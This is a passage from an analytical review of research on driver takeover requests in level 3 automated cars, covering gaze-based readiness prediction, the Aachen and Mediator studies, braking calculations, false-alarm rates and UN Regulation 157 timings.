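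For a driver who is looking at a tablet, like the one in the motorway scene, knowing where they look next barely helps predict whether the takeover will be unsafe. Of the 21 drivers who looked from the centre display to the road, 14 (67 per cent) had an unsafe takeover, as did 14 of the 19 (74 per cent) who looked from the display to the instruments.

A driver who doesn't look up at all is easier to judge. Four of the 88 drivers never looked at the road in their recorded glances, and all four takeovers were unsafe. A car could act on that without a database of sequences, but this check would have caught only four of the 41 unsafe takeovers.

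### Drivers who were already watching the road

The first reaction is more informative for drivers who were watching the road when the request came. Of these 35 drivers, eight took over unsafely. Eleven glanced at a mirror and back to the road, and all took over safely. Ten kept looking at the road, and one of them failed. Fourteen glanced at the instruments and back, and seven of them failed.

If glancing at the instruments made no difference, seven or more of the eight failures would fall among those 14 drivers only about 0.3 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the grouping was chosen after looking at the results. In the second study alone, two of the five drivers who checked the instruments failed, as did one of the eight others who started on the road. Drivers who checked the instruments again failed more often, but 13 drivers are too few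 to establish whether the difference is real.

The glance at the instruments may itself cause some failures, because reading a warning takes time. Or it may only mark drivers who haven't understood the scene, since those who have already seen the obstacle don't need to look for an explanation. Herzberger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They conclude that warnings in the instrument panel don't seem very helpful, and suggest showing them on the centre display or a head-up display instead.

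This would probably help drivers, but it would also make the recorded sequences obsolete. "Centre display, instruments, road" was the most common sequence in the two studies, perhaps because the warning drew people's eyes to the instruments. The same people would look elsewhere in a car that shows its warning on the windscreen, so a carmaker could not simply reuse data from another car model.

Mirror glances might transfer better, since every driver who wants to change lanes should check for traffic. Across all the sequences, 5 of the 24 drivers who looked in any mirror had an unsafe takeover (21 per cent), compared with 36 of the 64 who did not (56 per cent). This is consistent with the Leeds result on mirror glances, which concerned how soon drivers acted, not how safely. But most of the drivers who checked a mirror in the Aachen studies had not been looking at the tablet, and of the six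 who had, three failed.

### How much data the method would need

Herzberger and colleagues acknowledge the small numbers. They say the first study was an initial analysis of whether the diagnostic takeover request could work in principle, and was never meant to produce a complete data set. They consider simulator studies too slow and expensive to collect a representative sample of every sequence. They ran the second study because the first was so small, and they regard the merged results as promising.

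That is a fair defence of running the studies, but it does not fully support their conclusion. Showing that the method can work in principle requires evidence that the driver's reaction adds to the information the car had beforehand. The published sequences cannot provide that evidence for the tablet players, the drivers the method is mainly for.

To estimate a failure rate of about 70 per cent to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 80 drivers who all showed the same sequence. The most common sequence occurred in 19 per cent of drivers, so they would have to test more than 400 people to study it. They would need about 1,000 to study "centre display, road", which occurred in 8 per cent. These figures apply to one scene, one warning and one kind of car.

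Fleets of cars on the road could supply far more takeovers, but unsafe ones should be much rarer than in the simulator studies, which deliberately made nearly half of the drivers fail. The three sequences that the researchers highlight preceded 23 of the 41 unsafe takeovers and 9 of the 47 safe ones. If those rates held on the road and 5 per cent of takeovers were unsafe, the car would flag 28 of the 50 unsafe takeovers in every 1,000, along with 182 safe ones. Only 13 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Each false alarm could make the car brake in its lane while a capable driver was about to take over.

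The order of three glances is also a crude summary of what a driver does, because it omits how quickly the driver looked up and how long each glance lasted. A driver who looks at the road for two seconds gets the same code as one who looks for a fifth of a second. Adding durations might separate safe drivers from unsafe ones better, and the Aachen group has started to add posture, shifts of weight and grip strength. But more measurements create more combinations, which require more data.

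### Other ways to use gaze during a takeover

*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) describes a model by Braunagel and colleagues that classifies drivers as ready or not from their gaze, the task they were doing and the complexity of the situation. As in the Aachen studies, the labels came from the quality of the takeover. Including the task as a separate input would avoid part of the Tetris problem, because a model can then learn what gaze adds to the prediction beyond the task.

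*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) uses eye movements during the takeover to predict how well the driver understands the scene. A car could make this prediction for sequences nobody has recorded before if it had learned which glances build understanding. However, the Delft experiment on the speed and quality of takeovers found that a driver can understand the scene and still handle the car badly.

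The car might also use a driver's gaze to help them. In the second part of its work for the AAA Foundation, the Michigan team tested systems that direct drivers' attention during a takeover. Drivers with a highly conspicuous version were less likely to collide with a secondary hazard. The experiment did not select drivers by their first glances, so it does not test the diagnostic takeover request. But it suggests that where drivers look affects whether they crash, and that a driver who looks in the wrong place may need to be shown the right one before the car cancels the handover.

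## Do takeovers improve when the car acts on these estimates?

A car that predicts a failing takeover can respond by, for example, warning the driver again or braking sooner. Testing whether this helps requires a comparison with a car that sends the same request but ignores how the driver reacts. RWTH Aachen ran a similar comparison with 20 drivers, and the Mediator project tested parts of a related system in simulators and on roads. Neither has shown that judging drivers' readiness makes takeovers safer.

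### Three designs in the Aachen simulator

In *Confidence Horizons*, Usai, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) tested 20 drivers, aged 29 on average, in two driving simulator scenes. One was the motorway scene with the broken-down vehicle. In the other, the car approached a crossroads on a rural road, and the driver had to avoid a vehicle coming from the right. The drivers were busy with a non-driving task when the takeover request came.

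Each driver experienced only one of three designs:

- In the baseline design (six drivers), the car sounded a takeover request and switched its automation off at once.
- In the braking design (seven drivers), the car did the same but made an emergency stop if the driver did not respond.
- In the attention-sensitive design (seven drivers), the car judged the driver's first glances before deciding what to do, as in the diagnostic takeover request.

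The attention-sensitive car sent its request and waited for the driver to look up. If the driver's glances resembled those that precede a successful takeover, the car waited for the driver to steer or brake and then handed over control. If they resembled those that precede a failure, it gave a second warning and monitored the driver again. If the driver's reaction was still poor, it started a minimum risk manoeuvre. Assessing the driver early was meant to leave time either for the second warning, with hard braking as a fallback, or for a gentler stop.

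This was a simplified confidence horizon. The researchers based the driver's half on the glances, but they took the automation's half from the scenes, because they knew when the car would reach its limit. The study therefore did not test whether a real car could have forecast that limit. The attention-sensitive design also had a richer display, with the red wall and green arrow described earlier, a hands-on-the-wheel symbol and the words "please take over". If this design had done best, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was the system's assessment of the driver or the display.

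### The results

Every driver went through each scene twice. The table shows how many succeeded, meaning they took over and resolved the situation without causing a crash.

| Scene and attempt | Baseline (6 drivers) | Braking (7 drivers) | Attention-sensitive (7 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, first | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Intersection, second | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Motorway, first | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Motorway, second | 5 | 6 | 6 |
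| All attempts | 15 of 24 (63%) | 17 of 28 (61%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

Usai and colleagues expected the attention-sensitive design to do best. It beat the baseline at the intersection, with 8 successes in 14 attempts against 5 in 12, but did worse on the motorway, with 8 in 14 against 10 in 12.

Comparing the attention-sensitive design with the braking design is more informative, because both cars could stop by themselves but only the attention-sensitive one assessed the driver. Their results differ by one takeover in 28. Whatever made the attention-sensitive design do worse than the baseline on the motorway affected the braking design just as much, so the second warning and the busier display are unlikely to be the main cause.

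### Why the baseline did better on the motorway

Chance could explain the motorway gap, which comes entirely from the first attempt, when five of six baseline drivers succeeded but only two of seven did in the attention-sensitive group. If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10 per cent of the time, and one at least as large as that on the first attempt at the intersection would occur more than half of the time. If the baseline group had also had seven drivers on the motorway, all seven would have had to succeed for the difference to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

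The baseline drivers' result on the motorway is also surprisingly good. In the two earlier Aachen studies of almost the same scene, only 16 of the 46 drivers who could play Tetris took over safely. Those drivers met the scene once, without practice, whereas some of the baseline drivers had presumably already dealt with the intersection. Practice mattered more than any of the designs. Across all groups, drivers succeeded in 17 of 40 first attempts and 31 of 40 second attempts. In second attempts on the motorway, the three designs performed almost equally well.

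Automatic braking may have changed what counted as a success. In the baseline car, a driver who reacted late could still swerve at the last moment, and the takeover counted as a success if nobody crashed. In the other two cars, the emergency stop might come first, and a driver who let the car finish stopping had not taken over, even if nobody was in danger. This would fit the identical low scores of the braking and attention-sensitive designs on the first motorway attempt. It doesn't fit the intersection, where the baseline did worst, so it is at best part of the explanation.

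The definition causes a larger problem for judging safety. The attention-sensitive design was meant to detect an unready driver and, if necessary, stop the car early, but such a stop still counted as an unsuccessful takeover. Usai and colleagues do not report how many unsuccessful takeovers ended in a crash and how many in a safe stop, so the design with the fewest successful takeovers might still have had the fewest collisions.

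Usai and colleagues also do not report how often the car judged its drivers correctly. The earlier glance studies give reason to doubt its accuracy, since sequences learned from one group of drivers were a poor guide to the next. A wrong judgment could give a capable driver an unnecessary second warning, or let an incapable one carry on. Without the error rate, readers cannot tell whether the idea failed or the car applied it badly. Usai and colleagues suspect that either the design or the experiment affected the result, and want to investigate possible side effects of the more complex design.

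Even a clear improvement over the baseline would have had little relevance to a real level 3 car, which should keep driving for a while after the takeover request instead of switching its automation off immediately.

### Eyes on the road, a grip on the wheel and a sensible action

After the drives, the researchers searched the recordings for a pattern that would distinguish successful takeovers from unsuccessful ones. They had data on the drivers' gaze, grip strength, steering, pedal use and weight shifts in the seat. Gaze alone was not enough to tell the two apart, because drivers who kept their eyes steadily on the road tended to succeed but sometimes failed. Only 11.7 per cent of successful drivers looked at any mirror more than once, so success in these scenes did not require repeated mirror checks.

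The pattern they settled on has three steps, each with a deadline counted from the request.

| Step | Deadline | Successful pattern | Unsuccessful pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orient | 1 second | Eyes on the road | Eyes elsewhere |
| Prepare | 2 seconds | Some grip on the wheel | No grip |
| Perform | 3 seconds | A sensible action | No action, or a dangerous one |

Of the successful drivers, 87 per cent followed the successful pattern, and 95 per cent of the unsuccessful drivers followed the unsuccessful pattern. These figures are weak evidence that the patterns can predict the outcome, because the third step is so close to it that a driver who does nothing for three seconds, or does something dangerous, has largely failed already.

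The first two steps, gaze and grip, are a better test because a car could check them before the driver acts. Using only these, the pattern classified 82 per cent of the takeovers correctly. How this compares with guessing depends on how many takeovers failed, which is unclear. The results table lists 32 failures, but the 95 per cent can't be a share of those, because 30 of 32 would be 94 per cent and 31 would be 97. The published percentages would fit 60 successes and 20 failures. In that case, always predicting success would have been right for 75 per cent of takeovers but would have caught none of the failures.

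The 82 per cent is probably too high for drivers outside the study. Usai and colleagues fitted the pattern and tested it on the same 20 people, each of whom contributed up to four takeovers. They also chose the deadlines to suit these two scenes. A driver with more time, or with a gentler problem ahead, could reasonably take longer than two seconds to grip the wheel.

Grip may also be better at revealing drivers who do not respond than drivers who respond badly. In the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, the high-risk drivers reached the controls as quickly as everyone else, so they would have passed the second step, but they then made worse decisions.

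Nobody in the study drove a car that responded to gaze and grip together, so the comparison of the three designs did not test the pattern. The researchers found it afterwards in stored data and say they still have to turn it into something a car can detect while driving.

Some of the drivers' suggestions would be much simpler to build. Six of the 20 wanted the takeover request to appear on the tablet as well, and four wanted a voice to describe the hazard instead of just a sound. Neither requires an estimate of readiness, and both would reach a driver who is looking down at a game. Most of the failures in the earlier glance studies began with a driver doing that.

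### What Mediator's software does with its estimates

Mediator's system, unlike the one in Aachen, can also act when no takeover is due. *Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes the situations it should handle. If a driver at the wheel is distracted or drowsy and automation is available, the system starts a handover to the automation. If the driver becomes drowsy while a level 3 system is driving, it tries to wake them up and checks whether this worked. A driver who wants control back gets it only after the system confirms they are fit to drive.

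The system uses takeover requests to prepare the driver for an unhurried handover when the route is about to leave the automation's operational design domain, and to guide an urgent handover when the automation's fitness suddenly drops. The broken-down vehicle would call for an urgent request, provided the car had detected it.

In *Guidelines safe HMI design* (2023), every handover follows the same sequence of three signals separated by two pauses. Van Grondelle, van Egmond and colleagues call this sequence a ritual and keep its order fixed so that drivers learn it quickly. The timing, strength and type of signal can change with the situation. An urgent request, for example, should combine several intrusive signals. The guidelines also recommend that warning times be adaptable to the person, and that after a first "wake-up call" the system keep the driver attentive until the takeover.

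This sequence resembles the two-stage request in the Aachen sketch, but its purpose in Mediator was to make every handover feel familiar. The attention-sensitive car in Aachen gave its second warning only to drivers who reacted poorly to the first.

### Three trials on the road

Mediator tested its ideas on public roads in Italy and Sweden with two vehicles, only one of which ran the decision software in full.

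| Trial | Participants | Who or what drove | How the system decided on handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 | A professional driver | Mostly by following a script |
| Sweden, first trial | 50 | A professional driver | Mostly by following a script |
| Sweden, second trial | 7 | The participant, with level 2 automation | Live, from the state of the driver and the automation |

In the first two trials, participants sat in the left seat of a right-hand-drive Jeep, behind a dummy steering wheel and pedals, while a professional in the right seat did all the driving. This let people experience the displays, lights, sounds and seat-belt signals of a highly automated car before one existed. Participants who "took over" never controlled the car, so these trials can show whether people noticed and understood a request, but not whether they would have steered safely round an obstacle.

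The Italian trial covered a 46 km route and served mainly to choose which signals to take to Sweden. The 16 participants trusted the system and rated its usability positively, and their criticisms helped the designers fix weaknesses.

The first Swedish trial compared Mediator's full set of signals with a simpler version, based on existing cars, that used mainly icons and sounds. All 50 participants experienced both. The handovers were scripted, but the car detected distraction and fatigue live and could respond with warnings. With Mediator's full set, participants spent less time distracted in total, and their longest unbroken spell of distraction was shorter. Fiorentino and colleagues consider the second result especially important for safety, because a long spell without looking at the road badly reduces situation awareness.

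This is the project's best evidence that responding to a driver's state can change it. But Mediator's version differed from the simpler one in more than its distraction warnings. It also continuously showed which mode was active and how long it would last. A driver who knows the automation will stop in two minutes has a reason to look up, even if no camera has detected their distraction. Participants liked this countdown, and they understood the takeover request better when it came with a reason.

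CORDIS reports that distraction could fall by up to 40 per cent, and cites an estimate that distraction plays a role in 5 to 25 per cent of crashes in Europe. If distraction-related crashes fell in proportion, this would prevent at most 2 to 10 per cent of all crashes. That assumption is generous, since the participants were not really driving and might have looked away more readily with a professional at the wheel.

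Fatigue was harder to influence and built up in the same way with both versions. Alerts during the handover somewhat reduced the tiredness caused by a monotonous task, but did not reduce sleepiness. A car can therefore detect that its driver is falling asleep but be unable to make them fit to drive in time. For such drivers, an estimate of readiness would be useful mainly for deciding to stop the car.

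### Seven drivers with the complete system

In the second Swedish trial, the software used live estimates of the driver, the automation and the surroundings. It ran in the research car that forecast its own automation fitness. Seven professional drivers each completed ten drives over several weeks, with different versions of the system.

The drivers rated the system quite positively and looked at its display less as the weeks went by. It was reliable overall, but its distraction warning was too sensitive. In this trial, a false alarm only produced an unnecessary warning. If the car used the same distraction estimate to decide whether to refuse a takeover, it might stop when the driver had only glanced away.

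The trial could not test that decision, because drivers using level 2 automation should be close to ready whenever a request comes. The limits it examined included roadworks and the fixed places where the automation's domain ended, which are much less demanding than a stationary vehicle seven seconds ahead. Some drivers said a system like Mediator would be more useful at level 3 and above. Fiorentino and colleagues call the trial exploratory and say its results may not apply more widely.

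The project tested its scripted handovers with 66 people who could not drive the car, and its live software with seven people who were supposed to be watching the road. It never tested a level 3 car that used live estimates to decide whether to hand over to a driver absorbed in a game.

### Mediator in driving simulators

Simulators can safely stage emergencies that road trials must avoid. Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues, in *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies*, report two studies at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and one at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany.

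The Israeli studies simulated level 2 driving, and drivers returned for a second session a week later. In the study on fatigue, one group could play a spoken and visual trivia game meant to stop them from becoming passive. This group kept better situation awareness than the group without the game. A separate function that pointed out road hazards drew both groups' attention and improved safety. The benefits lasted into the second session.

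The game result matters for measuring readiness because the researchers found no difference in fatigue between the groups, in either body signals or questionnaires. A car that relied on those body signals would have rated both groups equally fit, although one knew more about what was happening on the road.

Neither the game nor the hazard function required the car to compare the driver with the automation. The hazard function helped drivers whether or not they had played the game, so a car could offer it to everyone. This result, like the Michigan experiment that directed drivers' attention during a takeover, suggests that showing drivers where to look may help more than assessing how well they are looking.

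The Chemnitz study tested comfort and acceptance, with participants aged 19 to 75. It included level 3 driving and simulated failures of the automation. The ratings were high:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Would intend to use Mediator in a future car | 88% |
| Found driving with it comfortable | 90% |
| Found it easy to use | 95% |
| Expected it to make roads safer | 86% |
| Usability score | 85 out of 100 |
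| Average trust | 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 |

Men and women gave similar ratings, as did experienced and inexperienced drivers, but older people were slightly more positive. Participants preferred the level 3 mode to level 2, and thought a traffic jam was a good time for the car to take over so they could do something else.

Acceptance matters because drivers will switch off a system they dislike. But the 86 per cent figure measures what people expected, and people can trust a system whose estimates of them are wrong. High trust could even do harm if drivers stopped checking the road because they assumed the car would always warn them in time.

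### Recent work on adaptable requests

Research from 2025 and 2026 has continued to look for better ways to adapt the request, but there still seems to be no experiment in which a live estimate of readiness changed a level 3 car's request or its fallback. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) comes fairly close. In two simulator studies, participants typed text or searched for items on a screen while the car drove through rural and urban scenes. The researchers varied the time budget and showed the request either on a head-up display or lower down in the car, and examined the effects on drivers' situation awareness and mental state.

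They propose a long time budget and a head-up display when the surroundings are complex but the event is not hazardous. For a hazardous event in simple surroundings, they propose a shorter budget and the lower display. Both rules depend on the road, so a car could follow them without measuring anything about its driver. The rules came out of the analysis, so the participants did not test a car that used them.

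Liang and colleagues also conclude in their 2026 review that adaptive approaches are promising but need more research. In a convincing experiment, every driver would have the same display and automatic braking, and the only difference would be whether the car acts on its estimate of the driver. Researchers would count crashes and unnecessary stops as well as successful takeovers. To reliably detect an improvement in success from 60 to 80 per cent, they would need about 80 drivers in each group, more than ten times as many as in Aachen.

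## How much time does early detection gain?

A diagnostic takeover request is meant to let the car detect a failing takeover sooner than it could by waiting for the driver to steer or brake. The time gained is the interval between when the car can recognise a failing reaction and when it would otherwise have stopped waiting.

The Aachen researchers illustrate this gain in a diagram, but they don't report it in seconds in their accounts of the two glance studies and the three-design comparison. A rough estimate comes from the pattern they found after the comparison, which has deadlines of one second for gaze, two for grip and three for action. A car that judged gaze and grip would decide one second sooner than a car that waited for the action. The researchers fitted those deadlines to two scenes, so the gain could differ elsewhere.

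### When the car would otherwise stop waiting

If there is no obstacle, regulation determines how long the car waits. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) sets out the timings in UN Regulation 157. The car must make its warning more urgent within four seconds of the request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe fault. It may then brake at up to 4 m/s², so a car travelling at 130 km/h stops about 19 seconds after the request.

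Deciding at two seconds would gain eight seconds over that ten-second wait. Under this rule, the car could use that time to warn the driver again, but it could not start its minimum risk manoeuvre early unless there was a severe fault.

If there is a stationary vehicle ahead, the car can wait for the driver only until the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash. The regulation provides for this case with a separate emergency manoeuvre, in which the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² if a collision is imminent.

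### What a second is worth

That moment follows from the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The figures below are arithmetic, not measurements. Let v be the speed, T the time budget and t the time after the request when braking starts. The constant deceleration that stops the car just short of the obstacle is

a = v / (2 × (T − t))

At 130 km/h (v = 36.1 m/s), an obstacle ten seconds ahead is 361 metres away. The table compares this ten-second budget with the motorway scene's seven-second budget and with a three-second budget. A stop counts as impossible if it needs a deceleration of more than 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

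| | 10 s (361 m) | 7 s (253 m) | 3 s (108 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest start at 4 m/s² | 5.5 s | 2.5 s | Impossible |
| Latest start at 8 m/s² | 7.7 s | 4.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Braking needed from 2 s | 2.3 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² | Impossible |
| Braking needed from 4 s | 3.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | Impossible |
| Braking needed from 6 s | 4.5 m/s² | Impossible | Impossible |

With ten seconds, the car can wait 7.7 seconds before braking and still stop. Deciding at two seconds would gain 5.7 seconds and let the car brake less than a third as hard.

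Each additional second of delay raises the deceleration needed to stop by more than the second before it. Waiting three seconds instead of two to brake raises it by only 0.3 m/s², but waiting seven instead of six raises it by 1.5 m/s². If the car starts braking at 8 m/s² one second after the last moment when it could still have stopped, it hits the obstacle at about 87 km/h.

Gentle braking also helps the driver behind. After two seconds of braking at 8 m/s², the car has slowed from 130 to 72 km/h, and a following car that has not yet reacted is closing in at 58 km/h. At 2.3 m/s², the difference in speed after two seconds is only 16 km/h, so the following driver has much longer to notice the brake lights and slow down or change lanes.

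With three seconds to the obstacle, the car must start braking within 0.7 seconds. This leaves almost no time to assess the driver, so the car should brake immediately. If the motorway ends in a minute, the car can repeat its request several times without having to interpret a glance. Early detection is most useful between these cases, when the car has enough time to observe the driver but not enough to keep asking. The calculations leave out the time the brakes take to respond and any gap left in front of the obstacle, so a real car would have slightly less time, and less still on a wet road.

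### How soon a failing driver stands out

The car can detect a failing reaction only once it differs from how capable drivers react, and measurements from real vehicles show that capable reactions vary widely from one driver to another.

Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, tested professional truck drivers on a high-speed track in Germany. The truck drove itself at about 90 km/h, and the drivers could play a geography quiz on a tablet. They practised seven takeovers before the experiment. The researchers analysed data from 20 drivers and timed 162 takeovers that began with the driver's hands off the wheel.

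*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) describes an experiment in which 33 Volvo employees rode at up to 70 km/h on a Swedish test track. Their car seemed to drive itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat controlled it. After 30 minutes, the car sent a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach a stationary balloon car. Another car blocked the view of this obstacle, then swerved away three seconds before the participant's car would have hit the obstacle. To switch off the automation, participants had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

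The table also includes a simulator experiment by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*. The 60 participants were aged 20 to 76, and one group played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. The figures for this group are the times by which 90 per cent of drivers had acted, not averages.

| | First glance at the road | Hands on the wheel | First input or automation off |
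|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers, average | 0.4 s | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Volvo employees, 9 s budget, average | 3.4 s | 2.7 s | 4.4 s |
| Volvo employees, 18 s budget, average | 2.9 s | 2.7 s | 5.0 s |
| Tetris players, 90 per cent | 3–4 s | 6–7 s | 7–8 s |

The times in the last column end at different actions: a small steering or pedal movement for the truck drivers, the completed button press for the Volvo employees, and the use of a lever or the brake for the Tetris players. The truck drivers were also unusually well prepared. They had learned to expect the warning at the end of each straight, and were already looking at the road about half of the times it came.

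In an ordinary takeover, a car that assessed the driver's first glance at the road would save little time. The truck drivers' first input came an average of 0.7 seconds after that glance, and the Volvo employees switched off the automation one to two seconds after it. A car that needed a sequence of three glances would save even less time, because it would have to wait for the third.

The potential gain is larger for a driver who never acts, since the car would otherwise wait until it had to brake. But someone must decide how long the car should wait before treating inaction as failure. The average Volvo employee would have missed both early Aachen deadlines, which allow one second to glance at the road and two seconds to put a hand on the wheel, yet all 33 drivers avoided the obstacle.

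Twenty-six of the 33 drivers first looked at the display that showed the request, and six switched off the automation without first looking ahead again. Drivers in the Aachen simulators who looked from a tablet to the instruments often failed, but looking at the display was sensible on the Swedish track because the drivers had time to read the message and the obstacle was still hidden.

A slower rule would raise the alarm if the driver hadn't looked at the road after four seconds. By then, about 90 per cent of the Tetris players had looked. If the obstacle was ten seconds ahead, the car would still have 3.7 seconds before it had to brake at 8 m/s², and could stop by braking at 3.0 m/s² if it started immediately. If the obstacle was seven seconds ahead, the car would have 0.7 seconds left, and would need to brake at 6.0 m/s² even if it started immediately. The gain therefore depends at least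 as much on how early the car detects the obstacle as on how well it assesses the driver.

Some slow drivers will cope if they have enough time. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a woman in the 18-second group who was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat. She had to put everything away and move her legs before she could take over, but she avoided the obstacle too. A cabin camera could have detected her posture before the request.

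An early glance at the road doesn't show that a driver is ready. The distracted drivers in the simulator took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer, which Kuehn and colleagues treat as signs of awareness. A car can detect signs that a driver may not be ready after a few seconds, but it needs longer to confirm that the driver has understood the scene.

### The price of a wrong alarm

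An early decision is useful only if it is usually right. Suppose that 5 per cent of takeovers would fail, and that the car correctly classifies 82 per cent of both the drivers who would fail and those who would succeed. The 82 per cent is the accuracy of the gaze-and-grip pattern from the Aachen simulator, applied to both groups for simplicity, and the 5 per cent is an assumption.

Out of 1,000 requests, 50 takeovers would fail. The car would detect 41 of these failures and miss 9. It would also intervene needlessly with 171 of the 950 drivers who would have coped, so only about one intervention in five would be correct. The table shows how these numbers change with the failure rate.

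| Takeovers that would fail | Correct alarms | Missed failures | Needless interventions | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 205 | 45 | 135 | 60% |
| 5% | 41 | 9 | 171 | 19% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 178 | 4% |

Flemisch and colleagues expected early detection to reduce the number of minimum risk manoeuvres. But at a 5 per cent failure rate, a car that stopped after every alarm would make 212 stops, more than four times the number of failing takeovers. The car would have to recognise about 96 per cent of capable drivers to keep needless stops from outnumbering correct ones.

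Whether these errors are acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. For every failing driver it recognises, it intervenes needlessly with about four capable ones. That may be acceptable if the intervention is a second warning, although frequent false warnings could teach drivers to ignore them. If the car instead makes a full stop on a motorway, stopping early for one failing driver would have to prevent more harm than four needless stops cause.

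The benefit also depends on how the driver would have failed. If the driver does nothing and the automation stays on, the car can stop without early detection, as long as it brakes in time. Early detection then replaces a hard stop with a gentle one, which is a smaller benefit than preventing a crash. If the driver would take control and swerve into the left lane, braking late may not prevent a crash. Early detection could, but only if the car corrected the driver in time or refused to hand over control.

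The car could also brake gently for any driver who had not taken over after two seconds, without classifying drivers. With an obstacle ten seconds ahead, it would brake at 2.3 m/s². If the driver took over at four seconds, the car would have slowed by only 16 km/h. This would inconvenience more people than a good classifier would, but it would not depend on interpreting their glances. A fair test of the diagnostic takeover request should include such a car.

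### When the car stops needlessly

A minimum risk manoeuvre can reduce the danger to the people in the car while creating an obstacle for everyone behind it. Karakaya tested this in a simulator with 35 drivers, who encountered automated cars that stopped in their own lane, stopped on the hard shoulder or swerved left round an obstacle. The swerve represented an occupant taking over.

The surrounding drivers coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved, and worst when it stopped in its lane. A needless stop in its lane could therefore be harder for other drivers to handle than the lane change it replaces. A lane change isn't always safer than stopping, though, since swerving into an occupied lane may cause an immediate collision.

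The automated cars in this experiment were in the right lane, next to a hard shoulder, but the car in the motorway scene would stop in the centre lane. Karakaya advises against stopping in the centre or left lane because speed differences are greater there, so a crash would probably be more severe.

The danger continues after the stop, because the driver has to rejoin moving traffic from a standstill. In two of Karakaya's other simulator studies, most drivers who had let the car stop then pulled out slowly to the left around the obstacle, although they could have passed it on the hard shoulder. Even accelerating steadily at 2 m/s², a car needs 18 seconds to reach 130 km/h. Simulator drivers may take more risks than they would on a real motorway, but Karakaya still recommends that the car help drivers back into traffic.

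### When the car overrides a driver who is coping

Drivers may not accept the car's decision to stop. In one of these studies, 56 people experienced two minimum risk manoeuvres at 80 km/h. The car could have completed both safely by itself, but nearly two-thirds of the participants intervened in at least one. On average, they intervened six seconds after the car announced the manoeuvre, when it was already under way. Interviews suggested that they mainly wanted a different manoeuvre, usually overtaking on the left.

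Half of the study design tested whether blocking the driver would help. For one group, the accelerator and brake pedals did nothing and the steering wheel resisted. These drivers intervened about as often as the others, and some forced the wheel to turn despite the resistance. This group had more dangerous events in total than the group whose controls worked normally. Across the study, four drivers who moved left collided with traffic from behind.

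A driver who can force the car into another lane but cannot brake or accelerate has little chance of avoiding traffic there, so the result is evidence against blocking only some of the controls. It does not show what would happen if the car blocked all of them. Karakaya concludes that a car that overrides its driver must disconnect the steering wheel as well as both pedals. This requires steering without a direct mechanical link, and it means the driver cannot correct the car's mistakes.

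In the motorway scene, suppose the driver looks at the instruments, then checks the right-hand mirror and turns the wheel after four seconds. If the car had classified the first glance as a failure at two seconds, it would already be braking. If it still let the driver steer, the false alarm would slow the car somewhat, but if it blocked the wheel, it would prevent a safe lane change and leave the car stationary in the centre lane.

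Regulation 157 lets the driver end a minimum risk manoeuvre by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. It also allows the car to block an input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. To do this, the car must detect whether another car is in the way, which is a different problem from judging whether the driver's first glance looked competent.

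The car can also show the driver what it has detected. Karakaya tested this with 36 people, using a head-up display that marked lanes as free or occupied and recommended an action. When the left lane was occupied, the display cut the share of intervening drivers who chose to go left from 70 to 21 per cent. More of them stopped on the shoulder or passed the obstacle on the right. Some collisions still occurred, but the display reduced dangerous interventions without taking control away from drivers who were coping.

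## Should the driver get a fixed or a predicted amount of time?

A carmaker can give every driver the same amount of time to take over, or the car can predict how long the current driver will need and time its request to match. The choice matters most for drivers who are slow to take over. Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds, which leaves someone who needs five seconds to start driving only two seconds to avoid an obstacle. Mercedes-Benz has given its customers ten seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, which would leave the same driver five.

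### The four seconds and the ten seconds

Under the international rule for automated lane keeping, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system must make a takeover request (a "transition demand") more urgent within four seconds of issuing it. The system must also wait at least ten seconds after issuing the request before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. Neither figure limits how long the driver may take, and a manufacturer may escalate sooner or wait longer.

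The first request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a haptic signal, such as a vibrating seat. Within four seconds, it must include a haptic signal unless the car is stationary. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the request begins. A game on the driver's own tablet does not stop, so the six Aachen participants who wanted the request to appear on the tablet had identified a gap in these requirements.

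When the request must come depends on what ends the automated drive:

| Reason for the request | When the car must send it |
|---|---|
| A planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route | Early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
| An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck | As soon as the car detects it |
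| A failure that keeps the automation from meeting the regulation | As soon as the car detects it |

For planned events, the ten-second wait implies a minimum time budget. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres while it waits and another 163 metres while it brakes at the permitted 4 m/s². It must therefore send its request at least 524 metres before the exit, which gives a time budget of 14.5 seconds. At 60 km/h the minimum is 12.1 seconds. A car that slows down while it waits needs somewhat less distance.

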